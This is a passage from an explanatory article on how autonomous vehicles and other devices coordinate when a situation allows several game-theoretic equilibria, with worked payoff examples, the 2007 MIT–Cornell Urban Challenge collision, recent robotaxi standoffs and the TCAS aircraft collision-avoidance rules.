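# Interoperability and equilibrium selection among autonomous vehicles and devices

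## Coordination problems with more than one solution

Interoperability is the ability of separately built machines to work together. Self-driving cars, drones, delivery robots and other devices that choose their own movements need more than a common radio to do this. Two such machines can each follow a reasonable policy and still block or hit one another, because the right move for each depends on the move the other makes. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions, and it calls the people or machines making them agents. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent has reason to change its own. Many ordinary situations, especially on the road, have several equilibria. Equilibrium selection is whatever makes the agents play one rather than another.

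### The narrow street

Two cars approach each other on a street where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Each car can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, both get through, with a payoff of 3 for the car that goes first and 2 for the other. If both yield, neither moves and each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −10. In the table, car A's payoff comes first in each cell.

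| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 2 |
| **Car A yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call these numbers payoffs. A machine's payoffs represent the goals its builders gave it, and phrases such as "the car prefers" or "the car expects" are shorthand for those goals and for its software's predictions.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose A goes and B yields. If A switched to yielding, its payoff would fall from 3 to 0; if B switched to going, its payoff would fall from 2 to −10. So this is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning, so is B going and A yielding. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either car would gain by going when both yield, or by yielding when both go.

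There are two equilibria, and each car chooses only its own action. If A plays its part in "A first" while B plays its part in "B first", both go and they crash. If A plays its part in "B first" while B plays its part in "A first", both wait. Both cases are equilibrium mismatches, in which each agent plays its part in a different equilibrium. The waiting kind occurs on real streets. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* reported that driverless taxis from three companies blocked one another on a narrow road in Austin, Texas, in October 2026.

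More reasoning does not settle which car should go first. Car A should go if B will yield, B will yield if it expects A to go, and B should expect A to go if A expects B to yield. This reasoning is consistent, but equally consistent reasoning leads to B going first. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1987) compared such reasoning to a circular argument and called it especially perplexing when a game has several equilibria. He wrote that Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player, for some specified reason, already knows what the others are doing. Most of what follows concerns where that knowledge could come from.

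### Separate dice and a shared coin

Suppose first that the two cars run the same software, arrive at the same moment, and do not differ in any way that the software treats as relevant. Then they cannot reliably take different roles. They can at best randomise, and the narrow street has a third equilibrium in which they do so, called a mixed equilibrium.

To find the mixed equilibrium, let *p* be the probability that the other car goes. A car that goes gets −10 with probability *p* and 3 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 3 − 13*p*. A car that yields gets 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 2*p*. A car is willing to leave its choice to chance only if both options have the same average payoff, so 3 − 13*p* = 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2. Each car therefore goes one time in five.

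One car passes while the other waits in only 32% of encounters. Both yield in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and both go in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Each car's average payoff is 0.4, less than the 2 that even the yielding car gets when the other goes. The worse a crash would be, the more often both cars wait. If the payoff from a collision were −100 instead of −10, each car would go less than 3% of the time, and both would wait in about 94% of encounters.

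Self-interest accounts for very little of this shortfall, which arises mainly because the cars' random choices are independent. Even if one benevolent designer set the same probability of going in both cars to maximize their average payoff, the best probability would be one in six, and each car would average about 0.42.

The cars can coordinate by following a coin flip that both see. On heads, A goes and B yields, and on tails, B goes and A yields. Each car gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5. Neither gains by disobeying, so nobody needs to enforce the result. On heads, A knows that B will yield, so going brings A 3 and yielding would bring 0. B knows that A will go, so yielding brings B 2 and going would bring −10.

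In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal assigns each agent an action, and no agent can gain by deviating. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. His 1987 paper showed that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium if all players start from the same probabilities about the world, each makes the best choice for itself given its own information, and these facts are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The theorem does not determine which correlated equilibrium the players reach, so it narrows the selection problem but does not solve it.

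The signal can also be private. Aumann gave an example based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. A device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes at random and tells each driver only what that driver should do. Neither gains by ignoring the advice, and each averages 5, compared with 4.5 from a fair public coin. Private advice helps in chicken because both drivers do well when both swerve. It would not help on the narrow street, where mutual yielding is worth nothing and a fair public coin already gives two cars the best result they can get on equal terms.

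A traffic light is an everyday version of the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses it to illustrate a proposal by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf, who treat conventions as correlated equilibria. The light works only because drivers interpret it the same way. If car A took heads to mean "A first" and car B took heads to mean "B first", the cars would crash or come to a standstill every time. If either car ignored the coin, the other would have no reason to follow it.

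### Indifference, rival preferences and risk

A coordination problem is a situation with several equilibria in which agents do badly if they act on different ones. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave eleven examples, including two people trying to meet and two people rowing a boat in rhythm. He required that the agents' common interests outweigh their conflicts. The narrow-street case meets this requirement because the two cars' payoffs never differ by more than 1 within an outcome, while a failure to coordinate can lower either car's payoff by more than 10.

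A coordination problem is harder or easier depending on which solutions the agents prefer, and it is simplest when they have no preference. Drivers, for example, care little whether traffic keeps left or right as long as everyone does the same, so any shared hint is enough to settle the choice.

On the narrow street, each car does better under a different solution, because going first is worth 3 and waiting is worth 2. Lewis's example of an interrupted telephone call has the same structure if the call costs money, except that there is no risk of a crash. Each party wants the other to ring back and pay, but would rather pay than lose the conversation, and if both dial at once, both hear the busy signal. The conflict is small compared with the common interest, but it gives each side, or each side's builder, a reason to hold out for the solution that suits it.

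The cars must do different things, while drivers on a two-way road must do the same thing. This difference matters less than it seems to because, as Lewis pointed out, it depends on how one describes the actions. After a dropped call, calling back and waiting are different acts, but if both parties follow the rule "call back if and only if you made the original call", they are doing the same thing. Likewise, two cars that both follow "go if you arrived first" take different actions under one rule.

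A coordination problem can also have one solution that is better for everybody but riskier to attempt. For example, two automated vehicles travelling in convoy can each keep a short gap or a long one. Following closely saves energy and road space but depends on the other vehicle braking and accelerating in step. If both follow closely, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one does, it gets 0. A vehicle that keeps a long gap gets 3 whatever the other does.

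| | Other follows closely | Other keeps a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow closely** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Keep a long gap** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, and both vehicles do better in the first. Let *q* be the probability a vehicle assigns to the other following closely. Following closely then has an expected payoff of 4*q*, and the long gap has a certain payoff of 3, so following closely is better only if *q* is above 3/4. A vehicle that is 70% sure the other will follow closely should still keep the long gap, although both would do better if both followed closely.

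This threshold is the basis of risk dominance, a concept from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action has the higher expected payoff when an agent thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. When *q* is one half, following closely has an expected payoff of 2 and keeping the long gap has one of 3, so the long gap is risk-dominant, even though the equilibrium in which both follow closely has the higher payoff. Theorists disagree about which equilibrium rational players should choose. Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 for the one with the higher payoff, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and favoured risk dominance.

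Lewis made the related point that an agent has decisive reason to do its part in an equilibrium only when it is confident enough that the others will do theirs. The more confidence it needs, the harder the equilibrium is to reach. In a larger group, it must be more confident in each of the others. In Lewis's example, a millionaire will share out his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them first sends him ten dollars. Lewis thought it practically certain that the millionaire would never have to pay. A convoy of ten vehicles has a milder form of this problem if the saving appears only when all ten close up. If the vehicles choose independently, a vehicle must be about 97% sure of each of the other nine to be 3/4 sure of them all.

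Risk dominance does not select an equilibrium on the narrow street. Going is worthwhile only for a car that is more than 80% sure the other will yield. A car that thinks the other is equally likely to go or yield averages −3.5 by going and 1 by yielding, so it should yield. But yielding is B's action in one equilibrium and A's in the other, so if both cars make the safer choice, they end up at a standstill facing each other and each get 0. Caution therefore leads to an equilibrium when agents choose how closely to follow, but to a mismatch when they have to take turns.

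### What selects an equilibrium

If payoffs do not determine which solution people choose, something else has to. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), drew attention to solutions that stand out. He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. The most popular answer, as the American Economic Association recounts, was noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. The station is a focal point, a solution that each person picks because it seems the natural one for the other to pick, even though meeting there is no more valuable than meeting elsewhere.

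Focal points can make coordination much more likely. In another of Schelling's informal tests, three people had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order without conferring. Nine of the 12 people in the first role chose alphabetical order, as did 10 of the 12 in the second and 14 of the 16 in the third. If one person were drawn at random from each role, all three would have written ABC about 55% of the time, while three people guessing at random would write the same order about 3% of the time.

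Which solution stands out depends on who is choosing. In Lewis's analysis, the prominent solution need not be a good one and could even be uniquely bad, as long as the players notice it and expect one another to notice it. He added that when different solutions stand out in different ways, the players must also agree on which kind of prominence matters more. Students at one university are likely to agree because they share a great deal of background. Two control programs written by different teams share only what the teams happened to put in, and what stands out in one program's representation of a street may be missing from the other's.

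A convention is a stable way of choosing an equilibrium, which each agent follows because it expects the others to. According to Lewis, a convention can begin with an agreement, a focal point or luck. Once people have solved a problem one way, that solution stands out the next time, and each new success adds to the stock of precedents. In his full definition, everyone in a population conforms to some regularity in a recurring situation and expects the others to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and wants any remaining person to conform if nearly all the rest do. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have been just as ready to follow had the others followed it. All these conditions must be common knowledge.

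*Convention for One Thought*, a philosophical note of 2026, describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view, though critics have attacked almost every clause. The game theorist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge. Their objection has some force for machines, since two cars with the same right-of-way rule will pass each other safely even if neither program models what the other knows. Beliefs about beliefs become important when a machine has to work out an unfamiliar partner's rule, or when a builder has to decide whether to trust that other builders have adopted one. How a whole population settles on a convention is a further question, because individual cars may learn different ones.

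Under Lewis's definition, a convention is arbitrary because there is an alternative regularity that people could have followed instead. Keeping right works well in France but would be lethal in Britain, where drivers keep left. A carmaker can test a rule in millions of encounters with other cars that follow it, find no fault, and learn nothing about how it performs among cars that follow the opposite rule.

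A convention for the narrow street needs a tie-breaker, because "go" cannot be the rule for both cars. Any feature that both can observe and that assigns them different roles would do, such as arrival order or an identification number. The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) worked out the theory in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* for animals that dispute territory or food. They gave the name "uncorrelated asymmetries" to differences between the contestants that affect neither what each stands to gain nor its chances in a fight. They considered being the first to discover a resource close to an example, but doubted that any real difference is completely without effect.

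They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant that does something else cannot spread in a population that follows it. When animals ignore their roles and the harm from injury exceeds the value of winning, the stable strategy is a mixture, in which an animal escalates to a fight with a probability equal to the value of winning divided by the harm from injury. This mixture is like that of the cars that go one time in five. When both animals know who was there first, the mixture is no longer stable. Either "escalate if first, retreat if second" or "retreat if first, escalate if second" can take its place, and most fights disappear.

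A tie-breaker typically leaves two stable rules, each the reverse of the other, so it reduces the coordination problem without removing it. On the narrow street, each car gets 2.5 on average under either "first to arrive goes" or "first to arrive waits", if both cars are equally likely to arrive first. Two stable rules can remain even when the roles are unequal. Maynard Smith and Parker found that when one contestant has more to gain from winning, there is a "common-sense" rule that favours it and sometimes also a "paradoxical" rule that favours the other, though they gave reasons to think that the paradoxical kind seldom evolves. A car that would have to reverse a long way to make room has more to lose by yielding, which is a sensible reason to let it through, but builders may not all have designed their cars to do so.

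Tie-breakers also need good information. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that escalated fights return when the contestants know their roles only imperfectly. Suppose that both cars on the narrow street follow "first to arrive goes", and that each independently misjudges the order one time in twenty. In 4.75% of encounters, both cars believe they were first and collide, which is more often than if they chose at random. The average payoff drops from 2.5 to about 1.8, still far above the 0.4 from choosing at random, because in most encounters one car goes and the other yields. If the error rate rises above about 11%, a car that believes it arrived first does better to yield anyway, and the rule stops being an equilibrium.

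### Three levels of interoperability

Interoperability between machines has three levels. The lowest is message format. Two cars reach it when each can receive the other's transmissions and separate them into the right fields, so that a number sent as a speed is read as a speed. The next level is shared meaning, where both cars take "arrival time", for example, to refer to the same event, measured on the same clock. The highest is behavioural interoperability, where separately built machines can act compatibly as well as read each other's messages.

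Cars can meet the first two levels and still fail at the third. Suppose the narrow street is on a hill, and the cars exchange their arrival times and directions of travel. Every message arrives intact, and both cars agree that A came first and that B is heading uphill. A's builder programmed it to let the earlier car go first. B's builder programmed it to let the car heading uphill go first, since stopping and restarting on a slope is harder. Either rule would work well if both cars had it. Here A goes because it was first, B goes because it is heading uphill, and they collide. If B were first and heading downhill, both cars would wait.

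If arrival order is independent of direction, the two rules agree in half of all encounters, both cars go in a quarter, and both wait in a quarter. Each car then averages −1.25, well below the 0.4 that cars average when they choose at random. On a real street, emergency braking would turn many of the collisions into standstills, but the cars would still fail to pass each other half the time.

Lewis described the same failure between two people who share a language and a history. Suppose I called you yesterday, the line dropped, and I called back. Today you call me and the line drops again. We could follow yesterday's precedent in two ways. I could call back because I did so last time, or you could call back because the original caller did so last time. We both remember what happened and would describe it in the same words, so neither a clearer line nor a better dictionary would help. We lack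 a common rule for choosing an action from the facts, and two cars can lack one in the same way even after exchanging every message correctly.

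## How separately built machines come to act on different equilibria

The two cars on the hill had the same information but applied different tie-breakers. Other causes lead to the same result. One car's software may interpret the scene differently from the other's, or misjudge the other car's goal or next move. It may start planning from a different guess, rely on behavior learned in training, or follow its builder's instruction to press ahead. Bystanders see much the same thing in every case, with the cars either stopping or touching, so finding the cause usually requires the cars' own records.

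### Two sound rules that disagree

The cars on the hill averaged −1.25, and this figure does not depend on slopes or arrival times. Any two rules give the same average if each has its own car go half the time and the rules are statistically independent, meaning that knowing what one prescribes does not help predict what the other prescribes. Both cars then go in 25% of meetings, both yield in 25%, and one goes while the other yields in the rest, so each car averages 0.25 × (−10) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 2.5 = −1.25. Each car would average 2.5 if both builders used the same one of these rules, but when each builder uses a different one, the cars do worse than the 0.4 they would average by choosing at random, without any rule.

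Real rules would probably agree more often than that, since builders work from the same traffic laws. Suppose the rules conflict in a fraction *d* of meetings, and half of the conflicts end with both cars going. Each car then averages 2.5 − 7.5*d*, which falls below the 0.4 from random choice once *d* exceeds 0.28. Two rules that agree in 70% of meetings therefore still do slightly worse than random choice.

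The comparison also depends on how much harm results when both cars go. If the cars always braked in time and came to a standstill worth 0, two independent rules would average 1.25, and cars choosing at random in equilibrium would average 1.2. The two methods do equally well when each car gets −1 if both go, and the independent rules do worse when the harm is greater. Conflicting conventions are therefore more dangerous at speed than at walking pace, where they mostly waste time.

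When a car's rule selects "go", another car of the same make will certainly yield, but a rival with an independent rule will yield only half the time. Going is the better choice only if the chance that the other car yields is above 80%, so a car that can identify a rival should ignore its own rule and yield. A car that cannot tell the two fleets apart should still go if more than 60% of the cars it meets are of its own make. A builder with a large fleet can therefore have good reason to keep a rule that works badly with other builders' rules.

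When players need each other to succeed, there can be a vast number of incompatible solutions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contrasts such games with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those two-player games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can perfect a player without knowing whom it will face.

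Researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American convention that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate vision model described each road scene to both copies, so they had the same information. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the extra training.

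The experiment was small, and the models chose from a set of actions instead of steering anything. The untrained models also had a convention of sorts, because copies of one model share its defaults. The experiment therefore compared two conflicting explicit rules with one tacit rule that both sides happened to share. The result is still a fair picture of what can happen when builders replace a common default with careful local rules.

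### Different readings of one scene

Cars that follow the same rule can still have different information about the same situation. The best-documented case comes from the Urban Challenge, a race that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held at a former air base in California in November 2007. Eleven driverless cars shared the streets with human drivers, and MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided at low speed. The two teams compared their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) presents their joint analysis.

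Part of the explanation goes back to a test before the race. Cars had to cross junctions in order of arrival. Sensor noise made Talos's software briefly lose track of a waiting car. When the software detected the car again, it assigned a new identification number and counted the car as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. The tie-breaking rule was sound and applied to both cars, but Talos had the wrong order of arrival.

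MIT's team responded by replacing vehicle recognition with software that sorted objects into static and moving ones. To stop walls and barriers from appearing to move, the software classed an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. This worked well for most of the race, but it meant that cars waiting their turn or creeping forward were classed as static, along with concrete blocks.

Cornell's team handled the same noisy sensor data differently. Skynet's software estimated which readings belonged to which object, and its occasional mistakes produced phantom obstacles. One appeared during a tight turn with concrete barriers close on Skynet's right, and Skynet braked. The phantom vanished after about two seconds, but its effect on the route planner lasted long enough for the software to mark the lane as blocked. Skynet backed up, drove forward and stopped again.

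Talos meanwhile came up from behind. A bug in its map made the lane 3 metres too wide, so Talos drove past the DARPA car that was following Skynet instead of queuing behind it. At the stop line, Talos's software detected no moving vehicles nearby and planned a route around Skynet, which it represented as a cluster of static objects. As Talos pulled out to pass, Skynet's software found its path clear again, and Skynet moved forward at about 1.5 metres per second. Skynet's software disregarded Talos because Talos was outside the lane boundary in Skynet's map. It began to track Talos as a moving object only one second before the impact. Both cars went on to finish the race.

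Each car acted on a plan that would have been safe if the other had stayed where it was. In that sense they acted on different equilibria, with Talos going first in one and Skynet in the other. But neither program had chosen between the two orders, because neither treated the other car as about to make its own choice. Fletcher and colleagues attributed the collision to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicles". They listed seven contributing factors and considered all but the map bug to be results of hard design trade-offs. Talos would have given way if Skynet had been moving at more than 3 metres per second.

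This made it hard to assign blame. *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (MIT Technology Review, 2007) reports that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said officials had not determined which team was at fault.

### Guesses about the other car

A program can have another car's exact position and speed and still mispredict what the car will do next. Half an hour before the collision with Skynet, Talos was waiting at a stop line for Odin, team VictorTango's car. Odin stopped on entering the junction. Talos's software calculated that Odin, being stationary, would never reach Talos, so Talos set off. Odin set off too and was quicker, and Talos had to brake and swerve hard to the left.

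Later in the race Talos made the same inference about Ben, the car of the Ben Franklin Racing Team. Ben stopped at a junction, Talos began to turn across its path, and Ben then drove forward too. This time Ben stopped again and Talos got through first. A stopped car may be yielding, or it may have paused as the law requires before taking its turn, and its position and speed are the same in both cases.

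People use other clues to predict what a vehicle will do. According to Fletcher and colleagues, the human drivers in the race were unnerved that they couldn't make eye contact with the robots, and began watching their front wheels for signs of what they would do next. One driver mounted the kerb rather than pass in front of Skynet, although Skynet was stationary and there was room to get by. He allowed for the possibility that it would start moving, which Talos's software failed to do.

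Errors in estimating the other car's preferences can cause a similar failure, even when the builders have agreed on a rule. Suppose both cars on the narrow street give priority to the car that would have to reverse further. A would have to reverse 20 metres and B 30 metres, so B should go first. Each car can measure the space behind itself, but parked vans may hide the space behind the other. If A estimates B's distance at 10 metres and B estimates A's correctly, both go. If B estimates A's distance at 40 metres and A estimates B's correctly, both wait.

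### Starting points, habits and assertive settings

Many planning programs start from a rough guess and improve it until no small change helps, rather than comparing every possible solution. Their answer therefore depends on the initial guess. Skynet's planner chose its path this way. It searched a grid for a rough route, then had a second program smooth it, repeating this ten times a second. The joint analysis did not list this method among the causes of the crash, but when two cars meet, the same kind of method can determine which goes first.

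A planner for the narrow street might start by guessing the probability that the other car will go. It works out its own best reply, then the other car's best reply to that, and continues until nothing changes. Going is the better choice only if the other car's chance of going is below 20%. If the planner starts from a guess of 10%, its best reply is to go, the other car's best reply is to yield, and the calculation settles on going first. If it starts from 30%, it settles on letting the other car go first. Both results are equilibria, and neither comes from a planner error. But if both cars' planners start from 10%, both cars will go, and if both start from 30%, both will wait.

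Training can also lead machines to different equilibria. In self-play, a builder trains a machine against or alongside copies of itself, and the copies can develop habits that only those copies can interpret correctly. One fleet might learn to drift towards the kerb to give way, while another might drift the same way to start a wide swing around an obstacle. When a car from the first fleet gave way, a car from the second would then think it was going ahead.

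Finally, a builder may make its car assertive on purpose, because a car that always gives way can wait a long time in busy traffic. Suppose the drivers it meets on the narrow street yield 90% of the time. A car that always goes then averages 1.7, and one that always yields averages 0.2. A builder whose cars mostly meet cautious drivers therefore has a reason to choose the assertive setting. If a second builder tunes its cars to the same drivers, it will choose that setting too, and when the two companies' cars meet, both will go and each will get −10.

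The 2007 cars had a mild version of this problem. In a qualifying test, they had to enter their lane quickly to avoid heavy oncoming traffic, so the teams tuned them to do that. Talos and Skynet collided on a one-way road with no oncoming traffic. Both cars still tried to get into the outgoing lane at the best angle, and Fletcher and colleagues found that this funnelled them together.

### Standoffs between robotaxis

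Outsiders know much less about recent encounters between robotaxis, the driverless taxis now operating in several American cities. Most of the public evidence is short videos taken by passers-by, which show how the cars moved but not why.

The three-way standoff in Austin in October 2026 involved a car from Alphabet's Waymo, one from Amazon's Zoox, and a Tesla Cybercab. According to World Journal, vehicles were parked on both sides of the street. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way, with the Cybercab stuck behind a parked car, and the Zoox was coming towards them. In this account, the Zoox backed up little by little until a parked vehicle stopped it. The Waymo crept after it, although there seemed to be room to pass. The video clip of the standoff ends with the cars still stuck.

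*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese platform ifeng, cites the person who filmed the scene as saying that the Cybercab was the car that tried to reverse, more than once and without success. According to 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, a local radio station's summary of social-media reports, the Waymo had driven around the stopped Cybercab before meeting the Zoox. The accounts agree that the Waymo kept moving forward but disagree about which car tried to make room for it.

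The explanations are conjecture. The ifeng post blames companies whose programs cannot negotiate with one another, but a video cannot establish that. Some commenters accused the Waymo of bullying the Zoox. One suggested instead that the Waymo had mistaken the Zoox's front for its rear and was following it as if it were driving ahead. That is plausible because the Zoox is box-shaped and can drive in either direction. None of these accounts includes an explanation from the companies.

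The standoff may not have been an equilibrium mismatch. If World Journal's description is right, the Zoox was yielding and the Waymo was going, so both cars were acting as though the Waymo should go first. They got stuck because the Zoox ran out of road and the Waymo did not use the gap beside it. If the commenter is right, the standoff arose because the cars interpreted the scene differently, and the Waymo's software had not registered that two cars were competing for the same space. If the ifeng account is right and the Zoox held its ground, each car acted as though the other should give way. Only the companies' logs could settle which account is right.

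An earlier meeting in Austin, where a Tesla robotaxi and a Waymo came face to face at a narrow opening, looks more like the textbook case. According to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*, it took five minutes for one to get past the other. The duration is uncertain because the source is a motoring entertainment site that relied on a clip shared by a Tesla enthusiast.

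Cars from the same company also get stuck. In 2026 Miami New Times described a 21-second video of two Waymos standing motionless at a junction in Miami Beach while traffic builds up behind one of them, until one turns right. The person filming says that both cars were trying to turn and could not "figure it out", but this is an inference, since the video does not show what either car was waiting for. Waymo did not immediately reply to the newspaper.

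A longer jam occurred on a residential street in San Francisco on 6 December 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, a clip shows two Waymos so close together that their front wings appear to touch, with a third facing them. A worker opened the door of one, which then backed up by itself and let another drive uphill. CarExpert's *Video shows why robotaxis won't be replacing regular drivers anytime soon* reports that two of the cars had struck each other.

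These cases fit the earlier result that identical cars cannot reliably take different roles unless something distinguishes them. If both cars are programmed to wait when they meet a stationary car, neither moves. Waymo's cars presumably run much the same software and belong to one operator, which could give them a common tie-breaker or let them communicate. They still got stuck, which suggests that sharing a program is not enough to coordinate them, although the videos cannot rule out a fault or that a car misread the scene.

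Some face-offs have a simpler cause, such as a driving error. In November 2026, a passenger in a Cybercab in Austin photographed a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it, with a second Waymo behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the passenger's explanation that the first Waymo had turned into the wrong lane. A convention on who goes first would not have prevented that error.

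### How common the problem is, and whether better software will solve it

Some people in the industry have seen little to worry about. Bryan Salesky, who helped build the car that won the 2007 race and later ran the self-driving company Argo AI, recalled in Digital Trends' *Can't we all just drive along?* that the advanced cars in the race had dealt with other robots "without any issues". He added that Argo had seen no adverse interactions with competitors' systems in the San Francisco Bay Area or Pittsburgh, and did not expect to.

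The race records do not support the claim for the field as a whole. Fletcher and colleagues listed seven collisions or close calls between robots in six hours. Besides its crash with Skynet, Talos collided with Caroline, the CarOLO team's car, which it had also registered as a static obstacle. DARPA staff, who could stop any car by radio, prevented another collision by pausing Ben, but they had helped cause the danger by pausing another robot in the lane Ben was entering. Salesky's recollection may be accurate for his own team, whose car was not involved in any of the seven incidents. Fletcher and colleagues also noted that the robots handled many similarly complex situations successfully.

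Viral videos cannot be used to estimate how often today's robotaxis jam when they meet, because people film the jams and not the meetings that go smoothly. Crash statistics are also incomplete. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, has pointed out that most companies do not report how many miles their driverless cars cover, and that there is no clear standard for which incidents they must report (PBS, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). A standoff without contact may not appear in crash data at all.

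Tesla released footage with its robotaxi safety report that shows its cars stopping for competitors' vehicles. In one clip, Infobae reported, a Tesla stops completely while a Waymo swings wide on a right turn and enters part of the Tesla's lane. In another, a Tesla brakes at night for a car from Avride, a smaller rival, that pulls out too close. Neither Waymo nor Avride answered questions from Business Insider. The clips are evidence that one car's caution can make up for another's manoeuvre, but Tesla chose them to show its own cars in a good light.

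Hammond and colleagues call this problem miscoordination, which they define as the failure of agents with a clear common objective to align their behaviour. Strictly, a common objective requires identical preferences over outcomes, but they also include two self-driving cars on the same road, because a collision would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead would benefit either. They think miscoordination will tend to ease as AI systems become better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though it may remain a risk in the near term.

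Machines could take longer to settle on the same equilibrium when they have no time to communicate before a decision, or little or no previous experience of each other. Machines that learn on the job also face the problem of credit assignment. When several agents are learning at once, it is hard to tell whose action caused a good or bad result. After a standoff, a car's software might learn to be more patient even though the other car, or neither car, was at fault.

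Their expectation is most convincing for misread scenes. After the 2007 race, the teams ran vehicle-recognition software on Talos's recordings. It detected Skynet, but only in some frames, and it also produced false detections. Sensors and recognition software have improved greatly since then, and a car that recognises that a stationary object is a vehicle can allow for it starting to move.

When tie-breakers clash, the average is −1.25 even if both cars perceive the street perfectly and follow their rules without error, so better sensors cannot raise it. More capable software would help only if it could discover or infer the other car's rule and adjust in time.

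Greater capability also gives a builder more reason to make its cars assertive, because a car that better predicts which drivers will yield can go first more often and at less risk. Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" for failures of cooperation between agents whose interests only partly coincide, and they warn that more capable AI may make outcomes worse in such cases. Two builders who each want their own car to go first come close to that description.

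## The case for fixed rules agreed in advance

The simplest way to prevent clashes between tie-breakers is to give every machine the same one. If both builders in the hill example had programmed their cars to let the uphill car through, the cars would have passed each other every time without exchanging a message. A rule like this uses facts that the machines already observe, so it works even when there is no radio link and no time to negotiate. Because the rule is set before the machines meet, engineers can also simulate it, prove theorems about it and refuse to certify equipment that departs from it, which they cannot do with an arrangement that two machines improvise on the road.

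The best evidence for this view comes from aviation, where airliners have relied on a common rule for avoiding collisions since the 1990s, regardless of who built their equipment.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Two aircraft on a collision course at the same height face a vertical version of the narrow-street problem. One should climb and the other descend, and either can be the one to climb. If both climb or both descend, they may still collide. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, makes this choice for them. A booklet by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains how.

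Each TCAS unit detects nearby aircraft by sending radio queries to their transponders, the same devices that answer air traffic control radar. FAA slides list the range as 14 nautical miles and the processing cycle as one second. From the replies, the unit determines each aircraft's distance and usually its altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have about 51 seconds. The unit first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, typically an instruction to climb or descend.

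To choose between climbing and descending, the unit projects both manoeuvres forward to the closest approach, assuming that the pilots respond within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise. It then selects the mildest sufficient manoeuvre.

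A unit that has chosen to climb sends the other aircraft a message restricting it to descending, and repeats the message every second. Each unit must check for such a message before choosing a direction, and if it has received one, it normally takes the direction the message allows. One unit usually detects the threat slightly before the other, so the later unit follows the earlier one's choice.

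Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment. The unit with the higher Mode S address, an identification number unique to each aircraft's transponder, then reverses its choice. The address has no bearing on height, speed or danger, which makes it a nearly perfect example of the uncorrelated asymmetries that Maynard Smith and Parker looked for in animals. Both units will also get the same result when they compare addresses, which isn't guaranteed when they compare heights.

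TCAS combines fixed rules with communication between aircraft. In the 1950s and 1960s, designers tried systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft and found them impractical, partly because two aircraft need a dependable link to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. Regulators fixed the procedure in advance, including what each message obliges the receiver to do, so the aircraft do not bargain over it.

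This let competing suppliers build compatible equipment. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an online reference article, four companies sell it, and their products differ slightly but use the same logic to avoid collisions and coordinate manoeuvres. A product that does not meet the common standard cannot be certified.

The developers also tested the rule at length before airlines depended on it, running millions of computer simulations. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, and in 1987 an improved version for about 1,200 hours with the displays visible. The FAA reports that safety studies estimated less than a tenth as many near mid-air collisions with TCAS as without it. The same studies found that TCAS would itself cause a few. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends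 on accurate altitude reports and on pilots following its advice.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

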